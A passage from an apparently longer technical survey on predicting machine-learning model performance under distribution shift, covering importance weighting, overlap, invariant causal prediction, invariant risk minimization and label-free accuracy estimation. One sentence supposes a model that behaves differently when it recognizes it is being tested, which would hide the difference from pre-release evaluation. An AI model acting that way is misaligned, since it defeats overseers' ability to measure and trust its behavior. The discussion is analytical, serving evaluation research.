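The weights used so far to evaluate a fixed model can also go into the training loss, so that the model learns mainly from examples that resemble deployment. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that estimating deployment loss without bias generally requires weights, but finding the best predictor may not.

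Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof that weights are unnecessary when some setting of a model's parameters gives the true label probabilities for every input, and credits the original analysis to Shimodaira. At each input, predicting any other probabilities raises the expected log loss by a KL divergence, which is never negative. The true setting is therefore best however often each input occurs, so weights can't improve on it and may add variance. Weights help when no setting is right everywhere. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the weights influence where.

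Large neural networks can often fit every training example, so this compromise does not apply to them. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what weights do in that case. They trained a network on 10,000 small photographs of cats and dogs for 1,000 passes, counting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. After enough passes, Byrd and Lipton could no longer distinguish the results for most weights from those of unweighted training. They also compared the labels that different weightings gave each test image, taking a vote over nine random starts for each weighting. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on an image. Networks that differed only in their random start agreed 78% of the time.

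These were class weights, the kind used for label shift, but the usual explanation applies to any fixed positive weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain it with whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, long training with the standard cross-entropy loss moves a linear classifier toward the separating boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Extra copies don't change where the nearest examples are, so they don't change this boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain this effect formally.

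*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader result. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training. The simplest case in the paper is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the total change is also a weighted sum of those inputs. If no input is a linear combination of the others, only one set of parameters reachable from the starting parameters fits every example. Weighted and unweighted training that start from the same parameters therefore end at the same solution if both reach zero error.

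Zhai and colleagues extended the proof to very wide neural networks and to methods that adjust the example weights during training. They also analyzed L2 regularization, which here penalizes moving the parameters far from their starting values. If the training error still falls below a small ε, the network's predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most an amount proportional to √ε. The penalty changes the predictions substantially only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. The theorems assume extremely wide networks and very long training, but Zhai and colleagues cite tests on real applications in which stopping early didn't significantly help either.

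Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss function. Cross-entropy loss shrinks exponentially as the model's score for the correct label grows. Multiplying such a loss by 256 has the same effect as lowering the score by log 256, about 5.5, which becomes negligible as the scores grow without limit. If the loss shrinks like 1/score instead, a weight of 256 is equivalent to dividing the score by 256, which never becomes negligible. With losses of this kind, their networks had up to 9% higher test accuracy than networks trained with weighted cross-entropy. However, in the imbalanced problem they analyzed, a good weight for the rare class was about the cube of the imbalance ratio. This weight is not the density ratio, so the identity above can't justify it.

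Another partial rescue applies to retraining only a network's last layer, which has far fewer parameters. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that weights still work there but need to be larger than usual. In their mathematical model, with squared loss, let r be the ratio of common to rare examples, π the share of rare examples, and δ the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of retraining examples. The weight that equalizes the error on the two classes is

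r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ).

With 20% rare examples and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4 and the formula gives 7. If δ exceeds 2π, no finite weight equalizes the errors. In experiments on photographs of faces, smaller retraining sets also needed larger weights.

More recent work has focused on early training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified model of training, weighting does not change the end state, which agrees with Zhai and colleagues.

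These results suggest that weights on training data can shape a network if training stops early, the loss is suitable, or the network has few parameters relative to its data. Many networks used in practice meet at least one of these conditions. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the effect of extreme weights on the language model BERT took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas people typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. According to the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), developers of large language models also widely use weights, both on individual samples and on whole sources of text. Pretraining usually ends long before a model has fitted every text, so the theorems give no reason to expect weights to fail there. But developers mostly choose these weights to improve the model, and weights that don't come from a deployment distribution don't provide information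 about performance in deployment.

### Why overlap becomes implausible for text

The reweighting identity holds only if the training distribution covers the deployment distribution, and low variance also requires a moderate density ratio. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, studied the equivalent condition in medical and social research, where treated and untreated people must resemble each other. They showed that this condition becomes more restrictive as the number of measured variables grows.

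They show that if the density ratio always lies between 1/10 and 10, no classifier can tell equal numbers of training and deployment inputs apart with more than 91% accuracy. Higher accuracy therefore means that the ratio sometimes falls outside that range. A long document contains many small clues to its origin, and a classifier can combine them. For the ratio to stay within fixed limits as texts get longer, the average new information that each word gives about the text's origin must shrink toward zero.

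A toy calculation shows how fast the problem grows. Suppose words of a certain kind make up 10% of training text and 14.5% of deployment text, that nothing else differs, and that each word is independent of the others. For a single word, the second moment of the weight is

0.145²/0.10 + 0.855²/0.90 = 1.0225.

If words are independent, their second moments multiply, so a text of 200 words has d₂ = 1.0225²⁰⁰ ≈ 86, and 1,000 labeled texts have an effective sample size of about 12. At 1,000 words, d₂ is nearly 5 billion. Real words depend on one another, which can slow this growth, but real shifts also involve more than one kind of word.

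D'Amour and colleagues describe a tension that also applies here. Using more of the input makes it more plausible that the label probabilities given that input stay the same, but it also gives a classifier more ways to separate the two distributions. Using the whole text may make the label assumption reasonable but leave the weights useless. The weights are manageable if we use only the topic and length, but the model may then be less accurate on deployment texts than on training texts of the same topic and length.

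If the shift acts only through a short summary of the input, the density ratio depends only on that summary and the problem goes away. In the toy example, the mix of topics might change while the way each topic is written stays the same. The ratio then never exceeds the largest factor by which any topic's share changes, however long the texts are. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) learns such a summary and computes the weights from it, and its analysis accounts for the extra error when the summary omits something relevant. On six synthetic and real datasets, it had the highest average deployment accuracy of four variants. We can use unlabeled inputs to check whether a summary captures the change in the inputs, but not whether it captures everything that affects the label.

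### Reweighting language model evaluations

A benchmark score is an average over the questions its designers included. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that developers also publish scores weighted by how often each kind of task occurs in a few typical deployments. For a benchmark made of separate tasks, calculating a weighted score requires only the score on each task and each task's share of usage. If a model scores 90% on coding questions and 60% on legal ones, and a law firm expects four legal questions for every coding question, the model's weighted score is 66%, compared with 75% for an even mixture.

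*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) weights individual prompts to predict a model's score on a new benchmark from its results on old ones. The method assumes that every prompt that could appear in the new benchmark has positive probability under the old ones. It treats high variance in the weights as a warning sign, and the paper recommends responding by adding more diverse prompts or evaluating the model partly on the new benchmark. As the running example showed, low variance doesn't confirm that the label probabilities have stayed the same.

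*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026), which uses data on people's preferences between model responses, also checks for overlap. It reports the density ratios before any capping and how well a classifier separates the two datasets. The classifier uses a fixed encoder that turns each text into 384 numbers, so the check can detect only differences that this encoding preserves.

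In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe each question by a small profile, such as its subject and difficulty, and weight it by how common that profile is in deployment. This avoids estimating a ratio over whole prompts. Cheap signals, such as another model's grades, reduce the number of expert labels needed. Their experiments on eight benchmarks tested accuracy within each profile but not the deployment-weighted score, which remains a theoretical extension. That score assumes that a model is as accurate on users' algebra problems as on benchmark algebra problems of the same difficulty. This assumption could easily fail if users leave out information or ask several things at once.

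Safety benchmarks are harder to reweight because they consist largely of prompts written to provoke harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists sufficient sample size and representativeness as separate requirements for predicting deployment behavior. Reweighting can correct the proportions of the prompts in a benchmark, but it can't add the ordinary requests and long conversations that the benchmark left out.

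## Invariance across environments and causal prediction

Reweighting failed on rules A and B because it used both features, and only the shape keeps the same relationship with the label. A set of input variables is an invariant predictor if the label's distribution given those variables is the same in every environment. If we know such a set, any shift is a covariate shift in those variables, and the weights from the previous section work on them. We can't tell which variables these are from a single training distribution, so invariance methods compare labeled data from several environments and look for relationships that hold in all of them.

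### Testing every subset of variables

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the observation that if a fixed process produces the label Y from its direct causes plus random noise, the distribution of Y given all those causes is the same in every environment. This holds even if we change the causes or anything else in the system, as long as nobody alters the process that produces Y. The distribution of Y given its effects, such as a cough caused by pneumonia, may differ between environments.

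Their method, invariant causal prediction, runs this reasoning backward:

1. For each subset S of the input variables, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that Y given S has the same distribution in every environment. In one linear version, this means fitting a regression to all environments but one and checking whether its errors on the remaining one are larger than chance would explain.
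2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject at level α, for example 0.05.
3. Return the variables that appear in all of the kept subsets.

Let S\* be the set of direct causes and Ŝ the set that the method returns. The guarantee is

Pr(Ŝ ⊆ S\*) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds because, if the test keeps S\*, then S\* is one of the sets in the intersection, so the result can't contain anything outside it. A valid test wrongly rejects S\* with probability at most α, so the result is contained in S\* with probability at least 1 − α. The method may run thousands of tests, but the guarantee depends only on the one on S\*.

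The most important assumption is that no environment intervenes on Y's own mechanism. For example, Peters and colleagues study 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. To satisfy this assumption, they leave out the strain without a particular gene when they look for the causes of that gene's activity. The basic version of the method also assumes that no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. The environments can come from planned experiments, unplanned differences in time or place, or splitting one dataset by a variable that precedes Y. The dataset can't be split by Y or its consequences, because that would change the distribution of Y given its causes.

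In simulations with 100 settings and 1,000 datasets for each, the method's rate of false causes stayed at or below 5%, while the rates of all six alternatives reached 40% or more in some settings. But the method was conservative, and it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for an alternative called LiNGAM.

### Two environments for rules A and B

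In the running example, the shape X1 causes the label Y, which causes the color X2. Suppose the color matches the label with probability 0.95 in the first training environment and 0.80 in the second. For each subset, the table gives one of the probabilities that the method would compare, assuming enough data to ignore sampling error. The last two columns show alternative versions of the second environment.

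| Subset | Chance that Y = +1 given | First environment | Second, X1 = +1 half the time | Second, X1 = +1 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| X1 | X1 = +1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| X2 | X2 = +1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| X1 and X2 | X1 = +1, X2 = −1 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

If X1 keeps the same frequencies, the method rejects both subsets that contain color and keeps the other two, X1 and the empty set. These have no variable in common, so the method returns no variables. If the share of inputs with X1 = +1 rises from 50% to 80%, the overall frequency of the label changes too, so the method also rejects the empty set and returns X1.

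Both versions have the same causal structure, but only one has environments that vary in a way that exposes it. With a single environment the method always returns an empty set, and with unlimited data, adding environments can enlarge that set but never shrink it. Peters and colleagues prove that in linear systems with Gaussian noise, the method finds every direct cause if each input variable has an environment in which someone intervened on that variable alone. Two environments are enough if the second disturbs the noise in all the input variables at once.

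The guarantee about causes is not enough to forecast accuracy, because the method may return only some of the direct causes, and an incomplete set need not be invariant. Here X1 is the only cause, so someone who accepts the assumptions can correctly forecast that rule A will be right 85% of the time in deployment.

### Worst-case optimality and its price

If deployment assigned colors by coin flip, color would carry no information about the label, and no rule could be right more than 85% of the time. Rule A is right 85% of the time however colors are assigned, so no rule has better worst-case accuracy.

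The general argument is the same. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state the result as

f_causal minimizes, over predictors f, the maximum over Q of E_Q[L(Y, f(X))],

where L is the loss and Q ranges over all distributions that someone could produce by setting the input variables to arbitrary values while leaving Y's mechanism alone. All of Y's direct causes must be among the inputs.

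The worst case often does not occur. If color matched the label 90% of the time in deployment, rule B would score 0.90 and rule A would still score 0.85. Rule B is more accurate whenever the match rate is above 0.85, so dropping the color helps only if the shift is fairly large.

In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise between ordinary and causal regression for linear models. They fit one regression to the pooled data but penalize each variable according to how much using it makes predictions differ between environments. As the penalty grows, the result moves from the ordinary regression to the causal one, provided their conditions hold. The user still has to choose the penalty's strength, which amounts to guessing how severe the shift will be.

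With 40 variables there are about a trillion subsets to search. In the same paper, Gu and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a useful invariant subset exists is NP-hard for linear prediction with two environments, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in general unless P = NP. This holds even when the exact covariances are known, so more data would not remove the difficulty. It also holds when the environments are varied enough to determine the answer uniquely. In practice, people limit the size of the subsets or preselect a few variables. Peters and colleagues did both, preselecting ten genes for each target and testing subsets of at most three.

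### Invariant risk minimization

Testing subsets makes sense when the inputs are variables such as age or gene activity, which could plausibly be causes, but a single pixel could not. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels by the landscape, because most cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the background is unreliable. No single pixel corresponds to the background, so the network has to learn a suitable variable.

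Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, looks for a representation Φ of the input such that one classifier w on top of it is the best possible in every environment at once. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), such that w minimizes R_e(w′∘Φ) over all classifiers w′, for every e.

This is very hard to optimize, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They fix w as a single number, 1, that multiplies the network's output, and train on

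Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ].

If scaling all outputs up or down slightly would lower the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty applies. A larger λ puts more weight on invariance and less on accuracy.

IRM is less strict than invariant causal prediction in one respect. With standard losses, IRM requires only that the average of Y given the representation match across environments. Suppose Y is X1 plus noise, and the noise has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on X1 has coefficient 1 in both, so X1 satisfies IRM. But the distribution of Y around the regression line differs, so invariant causal prediction would reject X1.

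IRM also differs from invariant causal prediction in that it chooses the most accurate of the candidates that pass. In the version of the running example where invariant causal prediction returned nothing, the ideal IRM objective would select rule A, because guessing without any features is wrong half the time. Choosing by accuracy can backfire, however. Suppose the two environments differ in how often X1 is +1, but color matches the label 95% of the time in both. The two features together then pass the test, and IRM would use both, following the color whenever they disagree. Invariant causal prediction would still return only X1.

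### Why IRM can fail

According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a linear predictor that satisfies the IRM conditions on sufficiently diverse training environments stays invariant in all environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski worked out how many environments that takes. In their model, each input mixes invariant features, whose relationship with the label is the same in every environment, with d environmental features, whose relationship with the label varies. They assume unlimited data from each of E training environments. In the linear case, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if E > d. If E ≤ d, its solution relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only environmental features has lower training loss than the best invariant one.

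For example, there might be two environments and two environmental features, each with noise of variance 1. For label +1, the features average 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second; for label −1, the signs flip. Each feature alone has a different relationship with the label in the two environments, but their sum averages 3 times the label in both, with the same noise, so it appears invariant. In deployment, both averages for label +1 could become −1, and the sum would then predict the wrong label. In general, finding such a combination requires solving one linear equation per environment with d unknown coefficients, which is normally possible when E ≤ d. Images probably have far more environmental features than any dataset has labeled environments.

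For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a result that is worse for the forecaster. They construct a predictor that is almost identical to the best invariant one on the training distribution and nearly optimal under the IRM penalty. In environments whose averages are far enough from the training averages, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on almost every input, and its accuracy is close to zero if the environmental correlations reverse. A flexible network can use the invariant features where there are training data and the environmental features elsewhere. No penalty computed on the training data can rule this out, for the same reason that no learner could tell the two worlds apart in the earlier arguments about support.

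### Benchmarks and tests of causal features

In a large 2020 comparison on image datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no method, including IRM, that systematically beat ordinary training on the pooled environments, according to Nastl and Hardt. The choice of datasets may partly explain this result. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a rival benchmark, points out that six of the seven datasets in the comparison were not about spurious correlations.

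The exception was Colored MNIST, the image task behind the running example. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows that results on this task depend heavily on which environments are included. Color matched the label in 90% of images in one environment and 80% in another, and was reversed in 90% of images in a third. The methods tested did poorly on the third. Adding an environment with a 70% match left a large gap between performance in the worst environment and in the typical one, while adding one with color reversed in 80% of images nearly closed the gap. In medical data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found significant gains over ordinary training only when the spurious correlation was extreme, and even then accuracy stayed well below that of a model trained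 without the correlation.

Nastl and Hardt tested the causal idea more directly by choosing the causal variables by hand. They used 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about people, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural shift between settings. They sorted each task's features by causal role, based on research on the subject. In the diabetes task, they classed 4 of the 25 features as clearly causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features also included obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but may also change because of a diagnosis. Six features were effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure. Nastl and Hardt then trained about 42,000 models on the different feature sets.

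Models with all the features were the most accurate in both the old and new settings in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label. In all five tasks with features that were effects of the label, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new setting. IRM and four related methods never improved on ordinary training with the arguably causal features in the eight tasks where they could run.

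For forecasting, the change in accuracy between settings matters more than the accuracy itself. If causal features made performance more predictable, this change should be smaller with them. The change was significantly larger with causal features in 7 tasks and smaller in only one, where the causal model predicted the most common label. Even perfect invariance wouldn't make the change zero, since some inputs are harder to predict than others and their frequencies shift. Still, it is hard to find any forecasting advantage in these results.

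The conclusion doesn't seem to depend on how Nastl and Hardt sorted the features. To check, they trained another 468,000 models, removing or adding single features and trying 500 random subsets per task. Almost no subset did better than the full set. The exception was the task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. Accuracy on that task improved when they removed the feature for the skill being tested, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

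Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the supposedly causal features were often the unstable ones. In the income task, the relationship of birthplace and race to income changed a lot between settings, while many noncausal features hardly changed. They suspect wrong causal labels or unmeasured common causes. They also simulate data from

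y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r a list of others, and s is 1 in training. If s stays at 1, a model with all the features wins, and if it flips to −1, the model with x alone wins. As written, though, r is an input to y, so flipping s changes the label's own mechanism. The simulation supports dropping unstable features, whether or not they are causes.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) also gives hidden common causes as the explanation. If a hidden variable influences both the inputs and the label, and its distribution differs between environments, the label's distribution given its observed causes changes too. In one of the paper's simulations, Y rises with X inside every environment, but an ordinary model trained on all the environments together learns that Y falls with X, and IRM does much the same. Extra features that carry information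 about the hidden variable reduce the problem even if they cause nothing. That would explain why using all the available features works well.

Both replies are compatible with the theory. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute it either, but they argue that its assumptions rarely hold for data of this kind. Invariant causal prediction returned a nonempty set in only one of the six tasks where they applied it. An empty set is expected if hidden causes broke every invariance, but environments that are too similar also produce one.

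*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* offers another reply. It argues that ordinary training wins on popular benchmarks because they don't contain the harmful shifts in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found subsets of such benchmarks on which models with higher accuracy in training conditions had lower accuracy. These subsets sometimes made up more than half of the off-distribution examples. So good average accuracy can hide the failures that invariance methods are meant to prevent. But the search for these subsets relies on the examples' labels, which a forecaster doesn't have.

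A few deployment labels can make causal knowledge much more useful. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with a few candidate sets of variables, when it isn't known which set suits the deployment distribution. With plenty of training data and a limited shift in the inputs, the number of deployment labels needed to pick the best set is inversely proportional to the gap between its deployment error and that of the others, and no algorithm can choose reliably with fewer. The gap is very large in the running example. When rules A and B disagree in deployment, A is right 98% of the time, so a single labeled disagreement would nearly always identify the better rule.

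### When the label's own mechanism shifts

All of this assumes that the process producing the label stays fixed. Peters and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption by letting the process change in a few unknown environments and testing for invariance across the rest, but that doesn't help if the process changes in deployment.

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, handle that case with unlabeled deployment inputs. They look for variables S such that the label probabilities in environment e have the form

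P_e(Y = y | S = x) = ρ_y(x, ψ_e(x)).

The function ρ is the same in every environment, so it can be estimated from labeled training data. The function ψ changes between environments but doesn't involve the label, so unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate it.

The earlier cough example under label shift is a simple case. There, the share p of patients with pneumonia follows from the overall rate of coughing: 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26. Goddard and Xiang in effect repeat this calculation for each value of the other variables. If the records include age, for instance, the method could recover how pneumonia now depends on age, even if that relationship has changed completely. Here ψ is the rate of coughing at each age, and ρ is the formula that converts it into a probability of pneumonia.

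The method needs at least one effect of the label that responds to it in the same way in every environment. Choosing an effect that doesn't can make the predicted probabilities badly wrong. In the running example, suppose someone assumes that color always matches the label 95% of the time. In deployment, 22% of the inputs with X1 = +1 have X2 = +1, so the method calculates a probability of 0.19 that an input with X1 = +1 has label +1, when the true probability is 0.85. Training environments with match rates of 0.95 and 0.80 would have revealed the mistake before deployment, but two environments with a rate of 0.95 would not. In Goddard and Xiang's experiments, on simulated data and on measurements from a physical light tunnel, their method consistently outperformed the ordinary and invariance-based methods they compared it with.

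### Variables and environments for a language model

Attributes of a whole conversation are more plausible causal variables than individual words in a prompt, which are no better suited to the role than pixels in an image. A person or another model could label these attributes, which include the conversation's topic, its language, whether the user claims to be an expert, and whether the model has tools. Causal variables might also come from internal activations.

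Developers can divide their data into environments in many ways, since text comes from different websites, years and languages, and conversations come from different products. They often discard this information by mixing everything together. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same complaint about MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose makers shuffled the contributions of different writers. The rule against splitting data by consequences of the label still applies. If the label is whether a reply was harmful, a developer may compare conversations from two products but should not compare conversations that users reported with those they didn't.

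Whether the label's mechanism stays fixed across environments depends on what is being predicted. If Y is the correctness of an answer, the mechanism lies partly in the world and changes when a law is amended or a drug is withdrawn. If Y is the model's own output, the mechanism that produces it from the complete input is the model, which stays fixed as long as nobody changes the weights or the sampling method. The assumption of a fixed mechanism, which causes the most trouble in tabular data about people, therefore holds almost by construction when predicting a model's behavior.

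However, the complete input is too detailed to use as a set of variables. The forecaster has to find a short list of attributes that, when held fixed, keep the frequency of a behavior the same across environments, and such a list may not exist. Any omitted prompt detail that affects the output acts as a hidden cause, and its distribution may well differ between products. The forecaster could test a proposed list on several past deployments and would learn something if it failed, but a success would cover only the kinds of variation in those deployments. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, and every environment a developer can assemble before release is a test, then comparing those environments will not reveal the difference.

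## Estimating accuracy without labels, and regularities across many models

Invariance methods need labeled data from several environments. A forecaster often has only a finished model, one labeled dataset from the training distribution, and unlabeled deployment inputs. The aim is then to estimate what share of those inputs the model gets right.

### When the data determine accuracy

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, worked out when accuracy can be estimated without labels from deployment. Suppose we know the training distribution P(x, y) exactly and how often each input occurs in deployment, Q(x). Their Proposition 1 states that, for an arbitrary classifier, this information determines deployment accuracy if and only if our assumptions about the shift leave only one possible Q(y | x).

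If only one Q(y | x) is possible, we can calculate a classifier's accuracy directly. Suppose instead that two candidates remain, and they differ on some inputs that occur in deployment. On each of those inputs, the first candidate makes some label more probable than the second does, because each candidate's probabilities add up to 1. A classifier that outputs those labels is more accurate if the first candidate is true, and we can't determine from the data whether it is. Estimating the accuracy of any given classifier is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best classifier for deployment.

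In the earlier cough example, the share of patients with a cough rises from 11% in August to 26% in January. Whether we assume label shift or covariate shift changes our estimate of a rule's accuracy in January, and can change which of two rules looks better. A rule that diagnoses pneumonia in everyone who coughs is right 90% of the time under label shift but only 76% under covariate shift, because eleven in twelve coughers are then healthy. A rule that calls everyone healthy is right 80% of the time under label shift and 98% under covariate shift.

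People face the same choice when they use one language model to grade another. Suppose a grader approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and it approves 55% of a new model's answers. If the grader's two rates haven't changed, solving 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.55 gives an accuracy p of 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tested this correction in simulations where the true accuracy was 50% and the accuracy on the answers used to calibrate the grader ranged from 25% to 75%. The correction stayed unbiased, while estimators that assume equal accuracy on both sets of answers did not. But the correction would fail if the new answers were harder to grade.

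The proposition is about arbitrary classifiers. For a particular classifier, an assumption about that classifier can be enough. For example, Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the true labels disagree with the classifier no more than a trained critic does.

### Average thresholded confidence

A classifier normally gives each possible label a probability, and the highest is its confidence. If the confidences are calibrated, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, so the average confidence equals the accuracy. Developers can calibrate a model on held-out training data, but the calibration seldom holds after the data distribution shifts.

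Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, estimated accuracy by counting an answer as correct whenever the model's confidence in it exceeded a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the estimates were within about two percentage points of the true accuracy on three sets of photographs. The same threshold gave estimates of 10% and 44% on two sets of digit images, where the true accuracies were 25% and 64%.

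Garg and colleagues use the labeled data to set the threshold. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps:

1. Compute the model's confidence on labeled examples from the training distribution that it did not train on.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of these examples with confidence below t equals the model's error rate on them.
3. Forecast the deployment error as the share of unlabeled deployment inputs with confidence below t.

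Suppose a model gets two of ten held-out examples wrong, and its confidences on the ten are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.70 matches the number of errors because two examples fall below it, though they needn't be the two the model got wrong. On ten deployment inputs, the confidences are 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.82, 0.74, 0.68, 0.66, 0.61, 0.58 and 0.52. Five are below 0.70, so the forecast accuracy is 50%. Using the average confidence as the forecast would give 74%.

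Garg and colleagues compared ATC with other methods on image and text datasets. The table gives the average gap between forecast and true accuracy, in percentage points, after calibration on training data. The ATC column uses a variant that scores each input by the entropy of its label probabilities instead of by the highest probability.

| Shift | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, collected again | 6.0 | 0.8 |
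| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 17 groups of living things, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| The same 17 groups, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| 26 groups of objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the classifiers were trained on some subtypes of a broad category and tested on others, such as a dog classifier tested on breeds it was not trained on. ATC still did better than the alternatives, but its average error of 11 to 18 points is too large for most purposes.

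Garg and colleagues also prove that ATC is correct in a simple case. One feature fully determines the label, a second only correlates with it, and a linear classifier uses both. When the classifier puts positive weight on the second feature, all its errors and all its confidences below the threshold occur on inputs where that feature points to the wrong label. If the correlation weakens in deployment, such inputs become more common, but the fraction of them that are misclassified and the fraction that fall below the threshold don't change, so the forecast remains correct. This is a covariate shift, since the first feature determines the label in both distributions.

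ATC fails on the running example, which is not a covariate shift. The most accurate classifier in training follows the color, with a confidence of 0.991 when color and shape agree and 0.770 when they disagree. Its training error is 5%, so 5% of training inputs must fall below ATC's threshold. These come from the 18.5% of inputs where the features disagree, which all have the same confidence, so we have to pick 27% of them at random. In deployment the features disagree on 78% of inputs. ATC counts 27% of those, or 21% of all inputs, as errors, so it predicts an accuracy of 79%, while the true accuracy is 10%.

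Another approach is to train a second model and count its disagreements with the first as errors. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out that this overestimates accuracy when both models make the same mistakes. Its method instead trains a group of models and repeatedly pushes them to disagree with the original model on inputs the original seems to have misclassified. The method's guarantee requires that, on the errors not yet found, the group's members are either right or disagree with one another, which fails if they have all learned to rely on the same misleading feature, such as color.

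*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses a large external model for a second opinion, on the grounds that a model's own biases grow under shift. This may help if the external model hasn't learned the same shortcut. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), research on estimating performance without labels has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where the shift originates.

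### Accuracy on the line

Testing many models on the same pair of distributions provides a different kind of evidence. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks, and measured their accuracy on the training distribution and on shifted data. For many shifts, the two accuracies closely follow

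Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = a · Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + b,

where Φ⁻¹, the probit, converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The quality of the fit, R², is 1 if every model lies exactly on the line. It was 0.995 for 1,060 models of small photographs tested on a newly collected set, 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models, and 0.984 for 162 models of satellite images. Changes to a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

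On the new set of small photographs, for example, a later fit gives a = 0.842 and b = −0.216. A model with 95% accuracy on the original distribution should have about 88% on the new one. The bounds based on distance between distributions only limit how far apart the two accuracies may be, so they can't predict a specific drop.

Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Suppose inputs with label y, which is +1 or −1, follow a bell curve in d dimensions with mean yμ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). Suppose the shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ to γσ. Substituting these values gives

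Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖).

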